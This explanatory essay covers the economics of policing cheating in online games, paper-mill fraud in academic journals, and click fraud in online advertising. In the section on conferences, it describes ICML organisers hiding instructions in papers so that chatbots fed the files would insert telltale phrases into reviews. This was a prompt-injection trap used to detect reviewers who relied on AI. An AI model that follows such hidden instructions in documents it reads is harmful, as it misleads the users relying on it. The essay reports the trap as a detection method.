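A games company has reason to pay for all this if cheating makes honest players leave, spend less or start cheating themselves. In a survey of about 2,000 people, 42% of players said they had considered quitting games because of cheating and 55% said they had cut their spending (PocketGamer.biz, *PlaySafe ID report*, 2025). PlaySafe ID, which commissioned the survey, sells identity checks to keep cheats out. The market researcher Niko Partners surveyed more than 6,500 players in Asia, and 21% of those who play on PCs named cheating as the main thing that spoils their games (*How Cheating Will Cost Game Companies Money*). Neither survey measured what the players did afterwards.

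There is better evidence that cheating spreads. *Cheating in online gaming spreads through observation and victimization* (Kim and Tsvetkova, 2020) analysed 1.15 million matches of PlayerUnknown's Battlegrounds (PUBG), a shooter for up to 100 players, on one South Korean service in March 2019. The operator banned 0.3% of the nearly two million players for cheating, but 60% of players shared at least one match with someone it banned.

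The researchers counted how often a player encountered cheaters and then began cheating within a week. They compared the count with 1,000 versions of the data in which a computer had shuffled the players within each match, keeping teammates together and cheaters in cheaters' positions. Players who had only seen cheating, or had only been killed by cheaters, started cheating no more often than in the shuffled data. The rate was higher only among players who had both seen cheating and been killed by cheaters, more than once.

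The method shows that the excess is unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't measure the size of the effect, and the researchers had to estimate when most of the cheats began cheating. *Cheaters in the Steam Community Gaming Social Network* (2011) found that players whom Valve had publicly marked as cheats had more cheating friends than other players did, which could mean that cheats recruit their friends or that they choose each other. The PUBG study avoids this problem because the game matches players with strangers. If repeated exposure to cheats leads players to start cheating, banning a cheat after six games instead of 45 should prevent some new cheats as well as sparing victims.

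*Two Essays on User Behaviors in Online Games* (Ahn, 2018) examined a Korean role-playing game that had a financial reason to tolerate cheating. Some users ran several characters at once with bots. They made up 0.25% of users but brought in about 12% of revenue, so on average each spent roughly 54 times as much as an ordinary user. Their purchases rose by 79% after they began using the bots, and a statistical test detected no effect on other users' purchases.

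Ahn warned that the result might not hold if cheats became more numerous, and didn't recommend leaving the bots alone. Ahn's advice was to make the game less repetitive, because boredom had driven people to use bots. Revenue had been falling for two years and rose after the company followed this advice. The result probably differs from PUBG's because these bots mostly fought computer-controlled monsters, whereas an aimbot's victims are other customers.

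### What honest players give up

Some cheaters now use hardware called direct memory access (DMA) cards. A card plugs into the gaming PC, reads its memory without going through the processor and sends the data to a second computer, which displays the opponents' positions. The gaming PC runs no cheating program that an anti-cheat driver could find. Koskinas put the price of a full set-up at more than $1,000 in January 2025 and mentioned a $6,000 device in June 2026. These figures are rough, but they suggest that the method is expensive and not getting cheaper.

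The IOMMU defends against these cards by controlling which parts of memory each device can read. On many motherboards, it started too late to stop a card that acted while the computer was booting. A security notice by Sarvepalli (2025) credits two Riot employees with finding the flaw, which manufacturers then began to fix. The fixes also protect people who have never played a Riot game from the same kind of attack.

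On 19 May 2026 users reported that a Vanguard update had stopped most cards that were disguised as storage drives. PC Gamer's *Riot taunts would-be hackers using physical hardware to cheat* (2026) relays one user's claim that the cards stayed unusable after he removed Vanguard, and that only reinstalling the operating system would make them work again. Riot posted a photograph of a pile of cards and congratulated the owners on their "brand new $6k paperweight".

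Many people took this to mean that Vanguard was wrecking cheaters' computers. The next day Riot denied that Vanguard damages hardware or disables PCs, as Windows Central's *Congrats to the owners of a brand new $6k paperweight* (2026) reports. Riot said the cards would work again if their owners switched off the IOMMU, though not with Riot's games. BGR's *Is Riot's Anti-Cheat Really Bricking PCs?* concluded that people had misread a joke.

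There is no good evidence of permanent damage, but Riot's explanation doesn't answer all of the criticism. Ganti (2026), in *Riot remotely disables users' hardware with new Vanguard update*, argues that a games company should not disable a customer's device, that a false positive could affect an innocent customer, and that reinstalling an operating system can destroy data. False positives are a risk with cards that imitate storage drives because Vanguard has to distinguish them from real drives. Riot's reply didn't include an error rate.

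The wider objection is that the driver has access to everything on the computer, and the computer's owner has to trust Riot about what it does there. Some anti-cheat drivers use the methods of a rootkit, a program that hides deep in an operating system and conceals what it is doing. *If It Looks Like a Rootkit and Deceives Like a Rootkit* (2024) examines how closely four widely used anti-cheat systems resemble rootkits.

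Riot replied in 2024 that the driver has no network connection of its own and, outside a game, only blocks faulty drivers. A player can switch it off at any time but must restart the computer before playing again. Riot also said that much of Vanguard must stay secret because cheaters would use any explanation to evade it. That is true, but the secrecy also prevents players from checking Riot's other claims.

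*Watching the Watchers* (Collins, Muench and Chothia, 2025), an independent study of part of the software, found that Vanguard suppresses PatchGuard, a Windows feature that detects tampering with the kernel, so that it can place its own traps in the kernel. Vanguard also keeps a hidden copy of important game data that other programs can't read. The researchers praised these defences and concluded that a computer is rarely safer than when someone is playing Valorant or Fortnite. But players who install Vanguard let a games company replace part of Microsoft's security with its own, and probably few of them know it.

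On 24 June 2026 Riot responded to one complaint by introducing an optional mode in which the driver runs only while a Riot game is open. Microsoft had added a feature to Windows that keeps a tamper-resistant record of every driver loaded since the computer started, so Vanguard no longer has to run from startup to detect them. Riot says the record contains only each driver's name and digital fingerprint. The mode requires a recent version of Windows 11 and several security settings. About 34% of players' machines already qualified, and Tom's Hardware (2026) reports that the share was rising by one or two percentage points a month. Only about 3% of players lacked the necessary hardware. The others whose machines did not qualify would have to change settings, often in menus where it is easy to make a mistake.

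These settings also help separate honest players from cheats, because an honest player loses little by turning them on, while many cheating programs work only if they are off. Riot already requires some of them for suspicious accounts, and Koskinas says further checks will stay optional except for players in the most competitive play, at the highest ranks or on unusual devices. The new mode addresses the objection that the driver is always running, but not the objection to the access it has while people play.

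### Cheating software that only watches the screen

Much of this protection doesn't help against pixelbots, because they need only information that the player can see. The simplest pixelbots are short programs on the gaming PC, where Vanguard can look for them. Others send their commands through a small circuit board that imitates a mouse, and may leave much less on the PC to find.

Such software reacts quickly but can't reveal what is behind walls, as a wallhack does. It also has to send commands to the game, and Vanguard rejects mouse movements that don't come from the player's main device. In 2024 Koskinas said the screen-reading programs in League of Legends were not very good. Valorant is more vulnerable because a single well-aimed shot can kill. By June 2026 he was calling pixelbots "extremely impactful" in that game and naming them as Riot's next priority.

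AI has also made cheating software easier to write. Riot was seeing more distinct programs than ever, many of them used by only one person. Koskinas left simple Python pixelbots out of his chart of bans because they were so numerous and crude. He called them AI's favourite thing to make for Valorant. Detection that recognises known programs will work poorly on software with only one user, so Riot concentrates on the few routes into the kernel that such programs share, though pixelbots don't need those routes. Home-made software also makes prices a poorer guide, since someone who has a coding assistant write a program never visits a cheat-selling site.

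Riot seems to be keeping up with cheat makers for now. The share of ranked games with a detected cheat has stayed below 1%, except during the holiday outbreak, which pixelbots caused while Riot had stopped updating its defences. If the better pixelbots become cheap, Riot will have to rely more on detecting cheats from how people play. A shooter provides more evidence for this than a chess game, because players aim and fire many times in every match. A pixelbot that slows down enough to look human also loses part of its advantage. Server-side detection will therefore probably limit how much pixelbots can help, without eliminating them.

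Riot's main statistic would not reveal a failure of detection, because it counts only games in which Riot has identified a cheat. It could stay at 0.7% while undetected pixelbots became more common. Test accounts that deliberately run pixelbots would give an earlier warning, as would a rise in player reports that lead to no ban.

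## Academic publishing

Cheating in a game harms other players, who are usually the company's customers. A fabricated research paper harms the scientists who build on it and the patients whose treatment depends on it. Most of these people pay the journal nothing, and its paying customer may be the person who submitted the paper.

### How journals earn money

A subscription journal sells access, mainly to university libraries. Accepting one more paper brings in no extra revenue, so the journal can be selective, and libraries may cancel their subscriptions if it publishes a lot of poor work.

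Open-access journals are free to read and usually get most of their income from article processing charges (APCs), which authors pay to publish accepted papers. A university or research funder often covers the fee. Wiley, one of the largest academic publishers, counts the fee as revenue when it publishes the paper, according to its accounting note *Revenue Recognition, Contracts with Customers*. A journal earns nothing from a rejected paper, even if it spent weeks finding reviewers. At $2,000 a paper, a journal that rejects 100 fake papers gives up $200,000.

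Wiley also sells agreements under which a group of libraries pays a single fee for both reading and publishing. Wiley's income then depends less on each accepted paper, at least until the price is renegotiated.

### What a paper mill sells

A paper mill is a business that sells fabricated papers or places on their author lists. According to *How to fight fake papers*, mills advertise online, and the price of a place depends on its position in the list and on the journal's impact factor, a measure of how often other papers cite the journal. The first and last places cost the most. *The Challenges of Scientific Publishing*, an editor-in-chief's account, reports that places also cost more once a journal has accepted the paper.

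Some mills also arrange peer review for the papers they sell or supply citations to them. *A call for research to address the threat of paper mills* describes an analysis that traced 450 publications, with more than 800 authors at 300 universities, to a single mill.

Paper mills used to employ people with PhDs to write their papers. The mills reused templates, stock sentences and images to produce enough papers, and investigators learned to look for the repeats. A language model can write new text every time, which cuts the mills' costs and removes some of that evidence.

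*AI-Generated Scientific Papers* describes the newer way paper mills produce papers. The mill takes a public dataset, runs a standard analysis, has AI write the introduction and discussion, and sells the paper. Fraud is harder to prove in such a paper because its data can be real and its arithmetic correct. AI can also invent data realistic enough to pass statistical checks.

Singer (2025) argues in *Confronting the inevitable* that the cost of producing one more fake is falling towards zero while peer review remains expensive. Suppose a paper mill earns $1,000 for each accepted paper and journals accept one in five of its manuscripts. If each manuscript takes $300 of labour, the mill spends $1,500 per acceptance and loses money. If AI cuts the cost of a manuscript to $20, the mill spends $100 per acceptance and makes a $900 profit. Even if better screening cut its success rate to one in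 20, it would still make $600 per acceptance, so rejection alone would no longer put it out of business.

### Hindawi

In January 2021 Wiley paid $298 million for Hindawi, an open-access publisher with more than 200 journals. Wiley called Hindawi one of the world's fastest-growing scientific publishers in its press release, *Wiley Announces the Acquisition of Hindawi*. Hindawi's revenue in 2020 was $40 million, and Wiley gave its "low-cost infrastructure" as one reason for the purchase, according to Publishers Weekly's *Wiley buys open access publisher for $298 million*.

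Hindawi's journals ran many special issues, collections of papers on one theme put together by outside guest editors. These let a journal expand quickly without hiring staff, but they also let a paper mill publish dozens of papers by controlling one guest editor. According to one university's inquiry, somebody stole a doctoral student's identity to act as guest editor of two special issues, which contained many nonsensical papers.

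In September 2022 Wiley announced that it was retracting 500 papers because of manipulated peer review. The next month Nick Wise, a Cambridge researcher who investigates fraud, drew attention to a Hindawi journal that had grown from about 200 papers a year to 2,429. Times Higher Education's *Beware ballooning publication rates, says research fraudbuster* (2022) reports that Hindawi was examining accusations that the journal had published dozens of papers from paper mills.

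Wiley then suspended Hindawi's special issues for about three months. It added specialist staff, AI-based screening and checks on guest editors, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley paused Hindawi special issues amid quality problems, lost $9 million*. The special issues had been good business until the pause. Hindawi's revenue was $9 million lower in the quarter to January 2023 than a year earlier, but only $3 million lower for the whole financial year to April, so it must have grown by about $6 million in the other three quarters.

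Investors learned of the pause in March 2023, and Wiley's shares fell by 17%, cutting its market value by $400 million. Later that month Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science index, removed 19 Hindawi journals for failing its quality criteria. Those journals were 7% of Hindawi's total but published half of its papers, according to Journalology's *Delisted* (2023).

Removal from an index hurts a journal because many universities give researchers credit only for papers in indexed journals, so authors go elsewhere. From August to October 2023, Hindawi's problems cost Wiley $18 million in revenue. A Wiley executive attributed the loss to the pause, falling submissions at the delisted journals and other decisions the company had made for the long term. In December, Wiley announced it would drop the Hindawi name, according to Retraction Watch's *Wiley to stop using Hindawi name amid $18 million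 revenue decline* (2023).

Hindawi retracted more than 8,000 papers in one year, more than all publishers combined had retracted in any earlier year, Retraction Watch reported in *Hindawi reveals process for retracting more than 8,000 paper mill articles* (2023). Hindawi retracted nearly 11,000 papers over two years, and Wiley shut 19 journals, according to *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research*, a 2026 study in the medical journal BMJ.

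Wiley's research revenue fell by $37.6 million in the year to April 2024, to $1.04 billion. Without Hindawi, it would have been flat after adjusting for exchange rates. The research division's adjusted profit before interest, tax, depreciation and amortisation fell by 13%, or 4% without Hindawi.

### What made Wiley act

Wiley started retracting papers and paused the special issues before its shares fell and before Clarivate removed the journals, so neither event can have caused the pause. Wiley may have paused the issues because it feared these events, since publishers know that journals get fewer submissions after removal from Web of Science.

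A Wiley executive later wrote that the company had identified the paper mills and immediately alerted the industry. The blogger jamesclaims ridicules that description in *The Hindawi Files. Part 3*. Outsiders did contribute, since Times Higher Education credits Wise's work with hundreds of retractions. Most likely, outside investigators made the problem impossible to ignore, and Wiley then judged that a pause would cost less than waiting for someone else to act.

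The removal of the 19 journals probably had more influence on what happened next. Wiley closed its first four journals and made most of the retractions after that removal. The fall in the share price is harder to interpret because Wiley's results for the same quarter included a $99.8 million write-down in its education businesses.

The damage also stayed mostly within Hindawi. Wiley's other open-access journals published about 18% more papers in the year to April 2024. Authors avoided the delisted journals but kept publishing in Wiley's others, so a large publisher can lose one brand to fraud without losing the trust of most of its customers. This limits its reputational incentive to police every journal.

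### How fast fabricated papers are multiplying

In *The entities enabling scientific fraud at scale are large, resilient, and growing*, Richardson, Hong and colleagues (2025) tried to measure the problem across all publishers. They combined several experts' lists into a set of 32,786 suspected paper-mill products. Some of these papers shared text or images with supposedly unrelated papers. Others contained "tortured phrases", odd synonyms that software substitutes to hide plagiarism. They also collected records of retractions and of papers that had drawn comments on PubPeer, a website where scientists point out problems in published work.

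They fitted an exponential trend to each yearly count. If a quantity doubles every T years, then over t years it grows by a factor of

2^(t/T)

Over six years, their doubling times imply the following growth:

| Type of paper | Doubling time | Growth over six years |
|---|---|---|
| Suspected paper-mill products | 1.5 years | 16 times |
| Retracted papers | 3.3 years | 3.5 times |
| Papers with PubPeer comments | 3.6 years | 3.2 times |
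| All papers | 15 years | 1.3 times |

The share of all papers suspected of being fake would therefore grow about 12-fold in six years, and retractions would fall further behind. This would meet the definition of a lost race used for the games.

These rates can't continue for long. If 1% of papers were fake today, the share would be 12% in six years and an impossible 147% in 12. Demand also has a limit. Richardson and colleagues cite a survey of medical residents in southwest China in which 47% admitted to buying or selling papers, having others write papers for them, or writing them for others. With participation already that high, the number of participants can hardly grow 16-fold.

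The past growth may also be smaller than it looks. The study counts papers that somebody has flagged, so the count rises when more people look for fakes or when software makes them easier to find. The researchers acknowledge that fraud may always have been widespread. But they believe most papers from mills remain undetected. They also extrapolated from 2020 onwards, so the 1.5-year figure largely describes the period before ChatGPT. AI could have made the growth faster and harder to detect since then.

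Another part of the study suggests that some of the fraud would be cheap to stop. PLOS ONE, a large open-access journal, names the editor who handled each paper. The researchers looked for editors who had accepted more papers that were later retracted or criticised on PubPeer than chance would explain, and then for authors who sent their papers to those editors unusually often. This identified 45 editors, 0.25% of the journal's total, who had handled 1.3% of its papers but 30% of its retracted ones.

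About 6% of the papers the 45 editors accepted were retracted, compared with 0.2% of those accepted by other editors. The gap is partly due to how the researchers chose the group. But more than half of the 45 had also written papers that PLOS ONE retracted, which is unlikely to be chance. A publisher has the same records for all its journals and could run this test itself before outsiders report the papers.

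### Whether removal from an index deters

Removing a journal from an index punishes the party that earned the fees, but it works badly against paper mills, which can move to another journal. Richardson and colleagues tracked ARDA, an organisation that guaranteed its customers publication in the journals listed on its website. The list grew from 14 journals in January 2018 to 86 in March 2024. After Scopus removed several of the journals from its index, ARDA dropped them in May 2021 and replaced them with others.

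The papers in some of these journals should have made editors suspicious. One journal about HIV care published an article on roasting hazelnuts. In the five journals the researchers examined closely, 34% to 99% of the papers were outside the journal's subject.

Web of Science and Scopus each remove about a hundred journals a year, roughly a tenth of the number that publish suspected paper-mill articles. Some removals are for harmless reasons such as a merger, so a typical journal with fake articles has less than a 10% chance of removal in a given year. The risk is higher for journals that mills use heavily. Of the 39 Scopus journals on ARDA's list in 2020, Scopus later removed 13 (33%), compared with 0.5% of all its journals.

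How strongly the threat of removal from the index deters a journal from publishing fakes depends on how likely removal is and how long authors would stay away afterward. Suppose a journal publishes 1,000 papers a year at $2,000 each, and 100 of them are fakes that bring in $200,000 in total. If removal would drive away half of its honest authors, the journal would lose $900,000 a year. With a 10% chance of removal, the expected loss is $90,000 if those authors return after a year, so the journal makes more money by publishing the fakes. If they stay away for three years, the expected loss is $270,000, and the journal makes more money by rejecting the fakes.

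Removing journals from an index more often would strengthen the deterrent but would also hurt more honest researchers, whose papers lose value when their journal is dropped. Richardson and colleagues would rather separate the detection, investigation and punishment of fraud, and take all three away from organisations with a financial interest in the outcome.

### Screening papers before publication

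Publishers say they now stop many fake papers before publication. The main evidence is a January 2026 report for STM, an association of academic publishers, described in Times Higher Education's *‘Unseen’ efforts to catch paper mill outputs bear fruit* (2026). Since 2022 STM has run the Integrity Hub, a system that combines 15 detection tools. More than 35 publishers use it to screen about 125,000 papers a month, and it flags about 1,000 as suspected paper mill products.

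Publishers have also hired more research-integrity staff. Springer Nature's team has tripled in recent years to 55, and some companies employ more than 100 people on this work. This spending shows that a publisher can earn fees from authors and still police them.

The share of fraud that the Hub stops is less clear. The 1,000 papers it flags each month are 0.8% of those it screens. *Identifying fabricated networks within authorship-for-sale enterprises* cites an estimate that paper mills produce 2% of all submissions. If that rate held for the Hub, 2,500 of the papers it screens each month would be fake, and it would be catching at most 40% of them. Some publishers have put the share as high as one in seven, which would mean nearly 18,000 fakes a month and a catch rate below 6%.

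Some of the flagged papers may also be genuine. If the tools wrongly flagged only 0.5% of honest papers, about 620 of the 1,000 flagged papers would be false positives. Publishers can investigate before they reject a paper, but outsiders can't judge the tools unless publishers release the results.

A mill can also send a rejected paper to another journal. Sharing information lets publishers notice when the same manuscript arrives at several journals, much as a game company links a banned player's accounts. But AI can rewrite the manuscript cheaply, and thousands of small publishers are outside the Hub. The Hub screens about 1.5 million submissions a year, while publishers worldwide put out 5.7 million articles, reviews and conference papers in 2024. Some of the 1,000 papers a month are therefore probably published anyway.

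The BMJ study *Machine learning based screening of potential paper mill publications in cancer research* shows how hard it is to measure the fraud that journals miss. The researchers trained a language model on the titles and abstracts of cancer papers retracted as paper mill products, then used it to find similar wording in other papers. The model classified 91% of test papers correctly and flagged 261,245 (9.9%) of about 2.6 million cancer papers.

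The share of cancer papers that are fake could be much lower than the 9.9% the model flagged, because some flagged papers are genuine. Suppose the model correctly classifies 91% of fakes and 91% of genuine papers. It would then flag 9% of genuine papers, which accounts for nearly all of the 9.9%. The prevalence formula used earlier gives a true share of about 1%, and nine out of ten flagged papers would be genuine. If the model instead catches 87% of fakes and wrongly flags 4% of genuine papers, the true share is about 7%, and roughly four in ten flags are wrong.

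A journal could reasonably ask for raw data because of such a flag. The flag would be a poor reason to retract a paper, because researchers who write in a second language may also rely on stock phrases. A model trained on the wording of old templates may also miss papers that a chatbot wrote from scratch.

### Where help becomes fraud

Detecting AI-written text would not solve this problem even if detectors never made mistakes, because many honest researchers also use AI. By late November 2026 about half of new mathematics papers disclosed AI contributions, according to Quanta Magazine (November 2026), in *What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*

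Whether AI's contribution matters depends on what readers have to take on trust. A mathematician can check a proof no matter who found it, but a reader of a cancer paper can't tell from the text whether the experiment took place. An AI-written paper that accurately reports real results does less harm than a fabricated one written by a person, yet a text detector would flag only the first.

Credit is a separate issue, and mathematicians disagree about who deserves it for a sound result. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of them have signed, reserves authorship for humans. OpenAI signs papers as a company, and Anthropic lists its model Claude as an author. A researcher could therefore follow one group's rules and break another's with the same paper. All of these rules forbid selling a place on the author list to someone who did none of the work.

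Disclosure rules help journals to judge honest papers, but they do little to catch fraud, because a paper mill's customer can leave the statement out. If editors treat a paper more harshly because its authors admit to using AI, authors learn to keep quiet. A rule works better if there is no penalty for admitting to permitted help but there is one for hiding it. The NeurIPS position-paper track imposed such a penalty when it counted a failure to declare AI use as evidence for rejecting a paper.

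### Venues that don't charge for each acceptance

arXiv, a website where researchers post papers before peer review, charges neither authors nor readers. Conferences earn registration fees, and an accepted paper usually brings at least one author to the event, but big conferences already receive far more papers than they can accept. For both, an extra AI-written paper mostly means more work for moderators or unpaid reviewers, so they have reason to turn it away.

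In October 2025 arXiv's computer science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. It was receiving hundreds of review articles a month, and generative AI had made them quick to write. Under the rule, moderators don't have to decide whether AI wrote a paper. But the rule delays honest authors and leaves the screening to other venues, including journals that charge a fee for each paper they accept.

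Conferences also have to police their reviewers, who can save hours by having a chatbot write their reviews. In November 2025 Pangram analysed the reviews for ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, and classed about 21% as fully AI-generated.

In 2026, the organisers of ICML, another machine-learning conference, tried to catch reviewers who used chatbots. They hid instructions in the papers they sent out for language models to include certain phrases in their reviews. A human reader wouldn't see the instructions, but a chatbot given the file might follow them. The organisers picked the phrases at random for each paper, so an honest reviewer was extremely unlikely to use them by chance.

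The trap caught hundreds of reviewers who had agreed not to use AI, and the conference rejected about 500 of their own papers. This severe penalty also affected co-authors who may have known nothing about the reviews.

The evidence was much stronger than a text detector's score and cost very little to collect. But the method catches only people careless enough to give a chatbot the whole file, and reviewers now know to look for hidden text. The organisers will need a new trap each year, just as Riot has to keep updating Vanguard.

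## Fake clicks on advertisements

Fake clicks on advertisements cheat advertisers, who are the ad network's paying customers, whereas fabricated papers mostly harm people who pay the journal nothing. This should give the network a strong reason to stop fake clicks, but it also earns money on every one it misses.

### How a fake click makes money

An ad network, such as Google's, sells advertising space on many websites. Advertisers set a budget and bid for the space in automated auctions, often by stating the most they will pay for a click. When someone clicks, the advertiser pays the network, which keeps a share and passes the rest to the website. Suppose a website owner has a bot click on an ad that costs the advertiser $1 per click. The owner might earn 70 cents and the network 30 cents, while the advertiser has paid for a visit from a bot that won't buy anything.

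Advertisers also click on their rivals' ads. Once a rival's budget runs out, its ad disappears, and the advertiser that clicked on it can move into the better position without raising its own bid.

Both practices produce invalid traffic, meaning ad views or clicks that do not come from genuine interest. The term also covers accidental double-clicks and harmless programs that load ads while archiving web pages. Some advertisers pay for views instead of clicks, and bots can fake views too.

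### Whether advertisers can adjust their bids

In 2006 Google's chief executive, Eric Schmidt, suggested that the market would correct itself, because advertisers who noticed bad clicks would offer less for each one. "There is a perfect economic solution, which is to let it happen," he said. Many people took this to mean that Google didn't need to police clicks, and the company soon published a blog post titled "Let Click Fraud Happen? Um, No." That July Google paid $90 million to settle a click-fraud lawsuit, *Lane's Gifts v. Google*.

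*Click Fraud* (Wilbur and Zhu, 2009) examines Schmidt's argument with a model in which two advertisers bid for one ad space. The higher bidder wins and pays the lower bid, so neither advertiser gains by bidding less than a click is worth to it.

Suppose two advertisers bid for 100 genuine clicks a month, each worth $1 to either of them. Both bid $1 per click, and the winner pays $100. If both know that 25 fake clicks will arrive as well, the average click is worth only 80 cents, because a fifth of the 125 clicks are fake. Both then bid 80 cents, and the winner still pays $100 (125 × $0.80).

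In this case Schmidt was right about the advertisers, who pay no more than before, and the network's revenue doesn't change either. But the honest websites lose money, because a genuine click on their pages now earns them a share of 80 cents instead of $1, and the difference goes to the cheats.

The result depends on both advertisers knowing how many fake clicks to expect. Suppose instead that no fake clicks arrive in four months out of five and 100 arrive in the fifth, but nobody knows in advance which month it will be. Applying Wilbur and Zhu's model to these invented numbers gives the following revenue for the network:

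| Situation | Month without fakes | Month with 100 fakes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisers know which month is bad | $100 | $100 | $100 |
| They don't know, and are evenly matched | $80 | $80 | $80 |
| They don't know, and one values clicks far more | $90 | $180 | $108 |

Evenly matched advertisers make little profit on each click, so the winner protects itself with a budget that covers only 100 clicks. In a bad month, the budget runs out halfway through, and the loser gets the last 50 genuine clicks free because no third advertiser is bidding. This makes losing the auction less costly, so both advertisers bid only 80 cents. The network loses $20 a month, so it has good reason to fight fraud.

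In the last row of the table, a genuine click is worth $3 to one advertiser and $1 to its rival. Even in a bad month, the first advertiser's average click is worth $1.50, so it never limits its budget. The rival bids 90 cents because it assumes it could stop after 100 clicks if it won. The first advertiser wins and pays 90 cents for every click, including the fakes, and the network earns $8 a month more than it would without fraud.

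Wilbur and Zhu expect close competition for generic search terms and weak competition for brand names. A network interested only in profit might therefore filter clicks on "hotel" more carefully than clicks on the name of one hotel chain. Each advertiser would struggle to notice the difference because it would see only its own clicks.

### Whether better filters win business

Mungamuru and Weis (2008), in *Competition and Fraud in Online Advertising Markets*, reached a more favourable conclusion about the networks. In their model of websites, advertisers and ad networks, the networks have an incentive to fight fraud aggressively. A network with better filters gains an advantage over its competitors, according to the abstract of a talk Weis gave under a Google affiliation. The conclusion suited Google, which doesn't make the argument wrong but is a reason to examine the assumptions closely.

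Wilbur and Zhu's model has only one search engine, so it can't show the effect of competition. They doubted competition would help much. A search engine can't prove its filters are good without revealing how they work, and an advertiser that profits from clicks will probably buy them from every search engine anyway.

Competition works better if advertisers can judge clicks by their results. A shop that knows how many sales each network produces per dollar can move its budget without knowing anything about the filters. But Wilbur (2023), in *Revealed Preference and Welfare Considerations in Online Advertising Markets*, argues that most advertisers' spending is a poor guide to what ads are worth to them. Advertisers have trouble telling which customers would have bought anyway, and the people who buy the ads may have different incentives from the company that pays for them. The exceptions are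 advertisers that buy their own ads, aim for measurable results and try to estimate how many extra sales the ads cause, and Schmidt's self-correcting market needs many of them.

### Why stricter filters may need higher pay

Ad networks can fight fraud by making their filters stricter or by paying websites less for each click, which reduces the reward for faking them. In *An Economic Analysis of Online Ad Fraud Deterrence*, Chen, Kumar and Ray (2026) model a network that chooses both how strict its filter is and how much it pays per click. They find that as detection and fraud techniques improve, the network should make its filter stricter but may need to pay websites more.

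A stricter filter also rejects more genuine clicks, for which honest websites receive nothing. Suppose a network pays 50 cents a click, and its filter catches 60% of fake clicks but also rejects 15% of genuine ones. An honest website earns an average of 42.5 cents per genuine click. If the network tightens the filter to catch 80% of fake clicks, and it then rejects 20% of genuine ones, the website earns only 40 cents. Some honest websites may then leave for other networks, and as George Mason University's *Online ad fraud is a feature, not a bug* explains, advertisers will value the remaining traffic less.

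Raising the payment to 53 cents restores almost all of the honest website's income. But a cheat now gets paid for only 20% of fake clicks instead of 40%, so the cheat's average income per fake click falls from 20 cents to about 11 cents despite the higher payment.

Chen and colleagues also find that removing malicious websites can fail to reduce fraud. With fewer cheats left, the network has less reason to put up with a strict filter's false positives, so it may relax the filter and pay more. Each remaining cheat then has a reason to produce more fake clicks.

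In their model, if cheats lose only the payment when caught, the number of fake clicks each cheat makes is proportional to the average income from a fake click. Suppose ten dishonest websites each make 530 fake clicks a month under the strict filter, or 5,300 in total. The network removes four of them and returns to the filter that catches 60%, but still pays 53 cents per click. A fake click now earns about 21 cents on average, twice as much as under the strict filter, so each of the six remaining websites makes 1,060, and the total rises to 6,360. If the network removed the four websites but kept the strict filter, it would have only 3,180 fake clicks, but it might earn less because of the filter's false positives.

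Banned website owners can also open new sites. Some networks make this harder by requiring a minimum amount of traffic to join. Raptive, for example, has required 100,000 page views in the previous 30 days. The requirement resembles the dues that Friedman and Resnick described, although a cheat may be able to meet it with bots.

Wilbur and Zhu proposed letting advertisers set a different bid for each website, so that only websites full of fake clicks would lose money. Chen and colleagues consider this mostly impractical because networks choose automatically where ads appear and usually report results for the whole campaign, so advertisers can't tell which websites sent the worthless visitors. Google itself tried adjusting payments according to how well a website's visitors performed, but it applied the adjustment to the owner's whole account, so a good website could lose income because its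 owner also ran a bad one.

### Secret filters and outside auditors

An ad network can't publish its filters, because fraudsters would use the information to avoid detection. If they knew that the network rejected more than five clicks an hour from one address, they would stop at five. Alexander Tuzhilin called this the "fundamental problem of click fraud prevention" in a 2006 report on the Lane's Gifts case, according to Wilbur and Zhu. Advertisers therefore have to trust the network to reject fake clicks, even though it earns money from the ones its filters miss.

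If a network refuses to show ads to visitors it recognises as bots, a fraudster can learn what the filter misses by sending many slightly different bots and seeing which ones still receive ads. The network can avoid this by showing the ad, recording the visit as invalid and not charging the advertiser for it, much as Riot delays its bans.

Wilbur and Zhu proposed that a neutral auditor inspect the filters in confidence, as other bodies already audited newspaper circulation. They also suggested that search engines report how many fake clicks they detected for each search term. In June 2026 Google published instructions for a report that breaks down its credits for invalid clicks by campaign, according to the trade site PPC Land. The report is less detailed than Wilbur and Zhu wanted, but it gives advertisers useful information without revealing the filters.

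The closest thing to an auditor of advertising platforms in the United States is the Media Rating Council, a non-profit whose members include media companies, advertisers and advertising agencies. Its *MRC IVT Requirements and Processes for Pre-Bid* (2025) describes annual audits in which independent accountants inspect computer code, test controls and analyse data. Companies volunteer for these audits and must meet the council's standards to be accredited. Google's *Description of Methodology* lists the company's measurement of search clicks among the accredited services.

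The council divides invalid traffic into two types. Routine checks can find general invalid traffic, such as bots that identify themselves. Sophisticated invalid traffic, which includes bots disguised as people, takes much more analysis to detect. Accredited companies must filter the general type, but filtering the sophisticated type is optional. The council doesn't expect companies to find all of it and says a material amount very likely goes undetected. An advertiser can therefore learn from accreditation that a company follows certain procedures, but not what share of fake clicks it catches.

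### Ads shown to bots that said they were bots

*On pre-bid bot detection and filtration*, published by the research company Adalytics in March 2025, tested the companies that advertisers pay to avoid bots. It used seven years of records from three bots that visit websites for harmless purposes, such as archiving pages. The records covered more than two million websites and showed that ad networks had displayed ads from thousands of brands to these bots. Some of the bots identified themselves as bots and ran from well-known data centres.

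Many of the ads carried code suggesting that the advertiser was using a bot-avoidance service from Integral Ad Science or DoubleVerify. Several of the ad-selling companies involved had said they used a third firm, HUMAN Security, to filter bots. One Integral Ad Science tool that websites use labelled 17% of visits by self-declared bots as human, and 77% of visits by undeclared bots. PPC Land reported that Laura Edelson, a computer scientist who reviewed the findings, compared recognising self-declared bots to recognising a sock puppet holding a sign that identifies it.

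The companies disputed the report. DoubleVerify says in *Key Takeaways from DV's Response to Adalytics' March 28 GIVT Report* that it removes bot views from the bill after the ad has appeared. It examined all 115 of the report's examples. In 62 it found no sign that its service had been running, and in ten its records were too old to check. In the other 43, it says, it had correctly marked the visits as invalid. It also says that more than 90% of the examples involved URLScan, a security scanner that does not identify itself as a bot.

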